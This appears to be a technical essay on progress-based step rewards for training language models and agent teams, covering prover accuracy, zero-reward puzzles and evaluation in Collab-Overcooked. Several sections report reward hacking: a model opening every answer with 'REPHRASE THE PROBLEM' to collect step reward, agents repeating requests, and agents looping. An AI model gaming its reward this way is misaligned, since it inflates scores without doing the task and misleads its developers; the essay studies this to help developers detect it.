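Four attempts double the difference, while 32 nearly eliminate it. Four attempts also worked best in tests with a 2-billion-parameter model.

A prover doesn't have to be better than the model it helps to train. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for training both itself and a 9-billion-parameter model, even though both soon outperformed it. Training with progress gave more than 7% higher accuracy than training on outcomes alone, and it reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as much data. The verifiers also helped a model search for answers without further training, and accuracy was more than 8% higher than when a verifier picked the best of many complete answers.

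Setlur and colleagues cite the work on potential-based bonuses, which don't change which policy is best, but their score lacks that guarantee. It credits each step with its immediate progress and omits the later terms that would cancel that credit. This omission lets the score affect what a policy-gradient learner learns, which can help or mislead it.

In the blocked burner example, if Ben's chance of completing the repair is $q$, taking the stove apart scores $q - 0.1\alpha$ and the candle scores $0.3\alpha$, so the candle scores higher when $\alpha$ is greater than $2.5q$. Once Ben is good at repairs, only a very heavy weight on progress would make him choose the candle. While he succeeds only one time in ten, any weight above 0.25 is enough, and he may never practice the repair.

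### Tasks the model never solves

Progress scores should be most valuable when a model never succeeds, since the outcome reward is then always zero. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this with a puzzle in which ten paths, each with ten points, lead out from a center. The model must write out the path from the center to a given endpoint. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B never solved it.

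Prakash and Buvanesh tried ordinary training on outcomes and three methods meant to help with rare rewards, including their own version of Setlur and colleagues' progress scores. All four left the success rate at zero. At first, the provers never succeeded either, so every step's progress was zero.

They then used two provers based on models that could solve about 65% and 85% of these puzzles. About half of the steps or slightly more now had nonzero scores, but the success rate still didn't change. The model's answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters.

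Prakash and Buvanesh think the provers were too different from the model in training. The provers may also have been too strong. Each had four attempts, and if the attempts are independent and each succeeds 65% of the time, at least one will succeed 98.5% of the time. With a success rate that high, a serious mistake could lower the score, but a good step could hardly raise it. The experiment shows that a model can get nonzero step scores without learning to do the task. It used only one small model and one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show that progress scores always fail on unsolved tasks.

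When half of the training puzzles were easier ones with five paths of five points, the model learned to solve the hard ones too, with rewards only for correct answers. The easier puzzles had to require the same skills as the hard ones. When there were only two paths to search, the model learned to check two paths and stop. When the paths had only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases it still failed the hard puzzles. On an easier version that the model could already solve about 20% of the time, all four training methods succeeded.

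### Earning progress without doing the task

Setlur and colleagues also found a model exploiting its step rewards. In one set of experiments, they rewarded each step with the prover's chance of success after it, instead of the change in that chance. The model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover can solve the problem just as well after this step as before, so the step earned a high reward for doing nothing. Asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, the model restated the question, wrote down the right formula and gave the answer as 104,005. (It is 12,650.)

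Rewarding the level of progress would cause a similar problem in the kitchen. After round 4, the soup is cooked and progress is 5/6. If the team received a reward equal to its current progress every round, it could wait through rounds 5 to 7, receive 5/6 each time, and deliver in round 8. Delivering in round 5 would end the rewards. Setlur and colleagues instead rewarded the change in the prover's chances, which is about zero for a step that restates a question.

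An agent can still exploit a score based on changes if the "after" of one action isn't the "before" of the next. This can happen in Collab-Overcooked, which scores a request before Alice has done anything. If Bob asks for a pumpkin twice before she picks it up, he gets +0.241 both times. Sun and colleagues suggest using their request and response measures to improve models, but a developer who did so by rewarding every request would reward Bob for repeating himself. To prevent this, the program could reward each requested action only once, or only after Alice has carried it out.

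Training agents on learned step rewards can produce such loops. Abboud and Gal train a reward model to rank runs in the same order as the real reward does, while a group of agents trains on the model's scores. In their tests on crossing a grid, agents that explored too little began moving back and forth, and the reward model, which learned from those same runs, reinforced the pattern. More exploration reduced the problem, presumably because the reward model then had better runs to compare.

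### When the substitution is safe

**Evaluation.** Progress can replace success in a comparison of teams if a finished task always gets the highest value and the teams tend to fail in similar ways. The second condition is hard to check in advance. In Collab-Overcooked, progress ranked the five best models at level 3 in the same order as their success rates, apart from one tie, but at level 4 it ranked GPT-4o below Llama. An evaluator should therefore also report the success rate and, separately, the average progress of failed runs. If no team succeeds, progress is still worth reporting because it measures how far the teams got.

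**Diagnosis.** To find bad steps, an evaluator needs a measure that is right about each step, including setbacks, preparation and messages, but final progress doesn't have to equal utility. Before calling a drop in progress a mistake, the evaluator should check whether the next few steps recover more than the drop, as they do when Ben repairs the stove. If the measure is a chance of success, a step that scores zero can be either perfect or a harmless waste of time, and telling them apart requires a small penalty for each step.

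Adding progress to the real reward during training is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged if the program uses the learner's own discount factor and sets the potential to zero at every ending. Even then, a team can settle on a poor equilibrium. A developer who gives up the guarantee for stronger guidance, as Setlur and colleagues did, should keep the outcome reward in the score and choose the final model by its success rate on new tasks. If progress keeps rising during training while success stays flat, the agents are probably learning to raise the progress score without getting better at the task, and the developer should check what they are doing.
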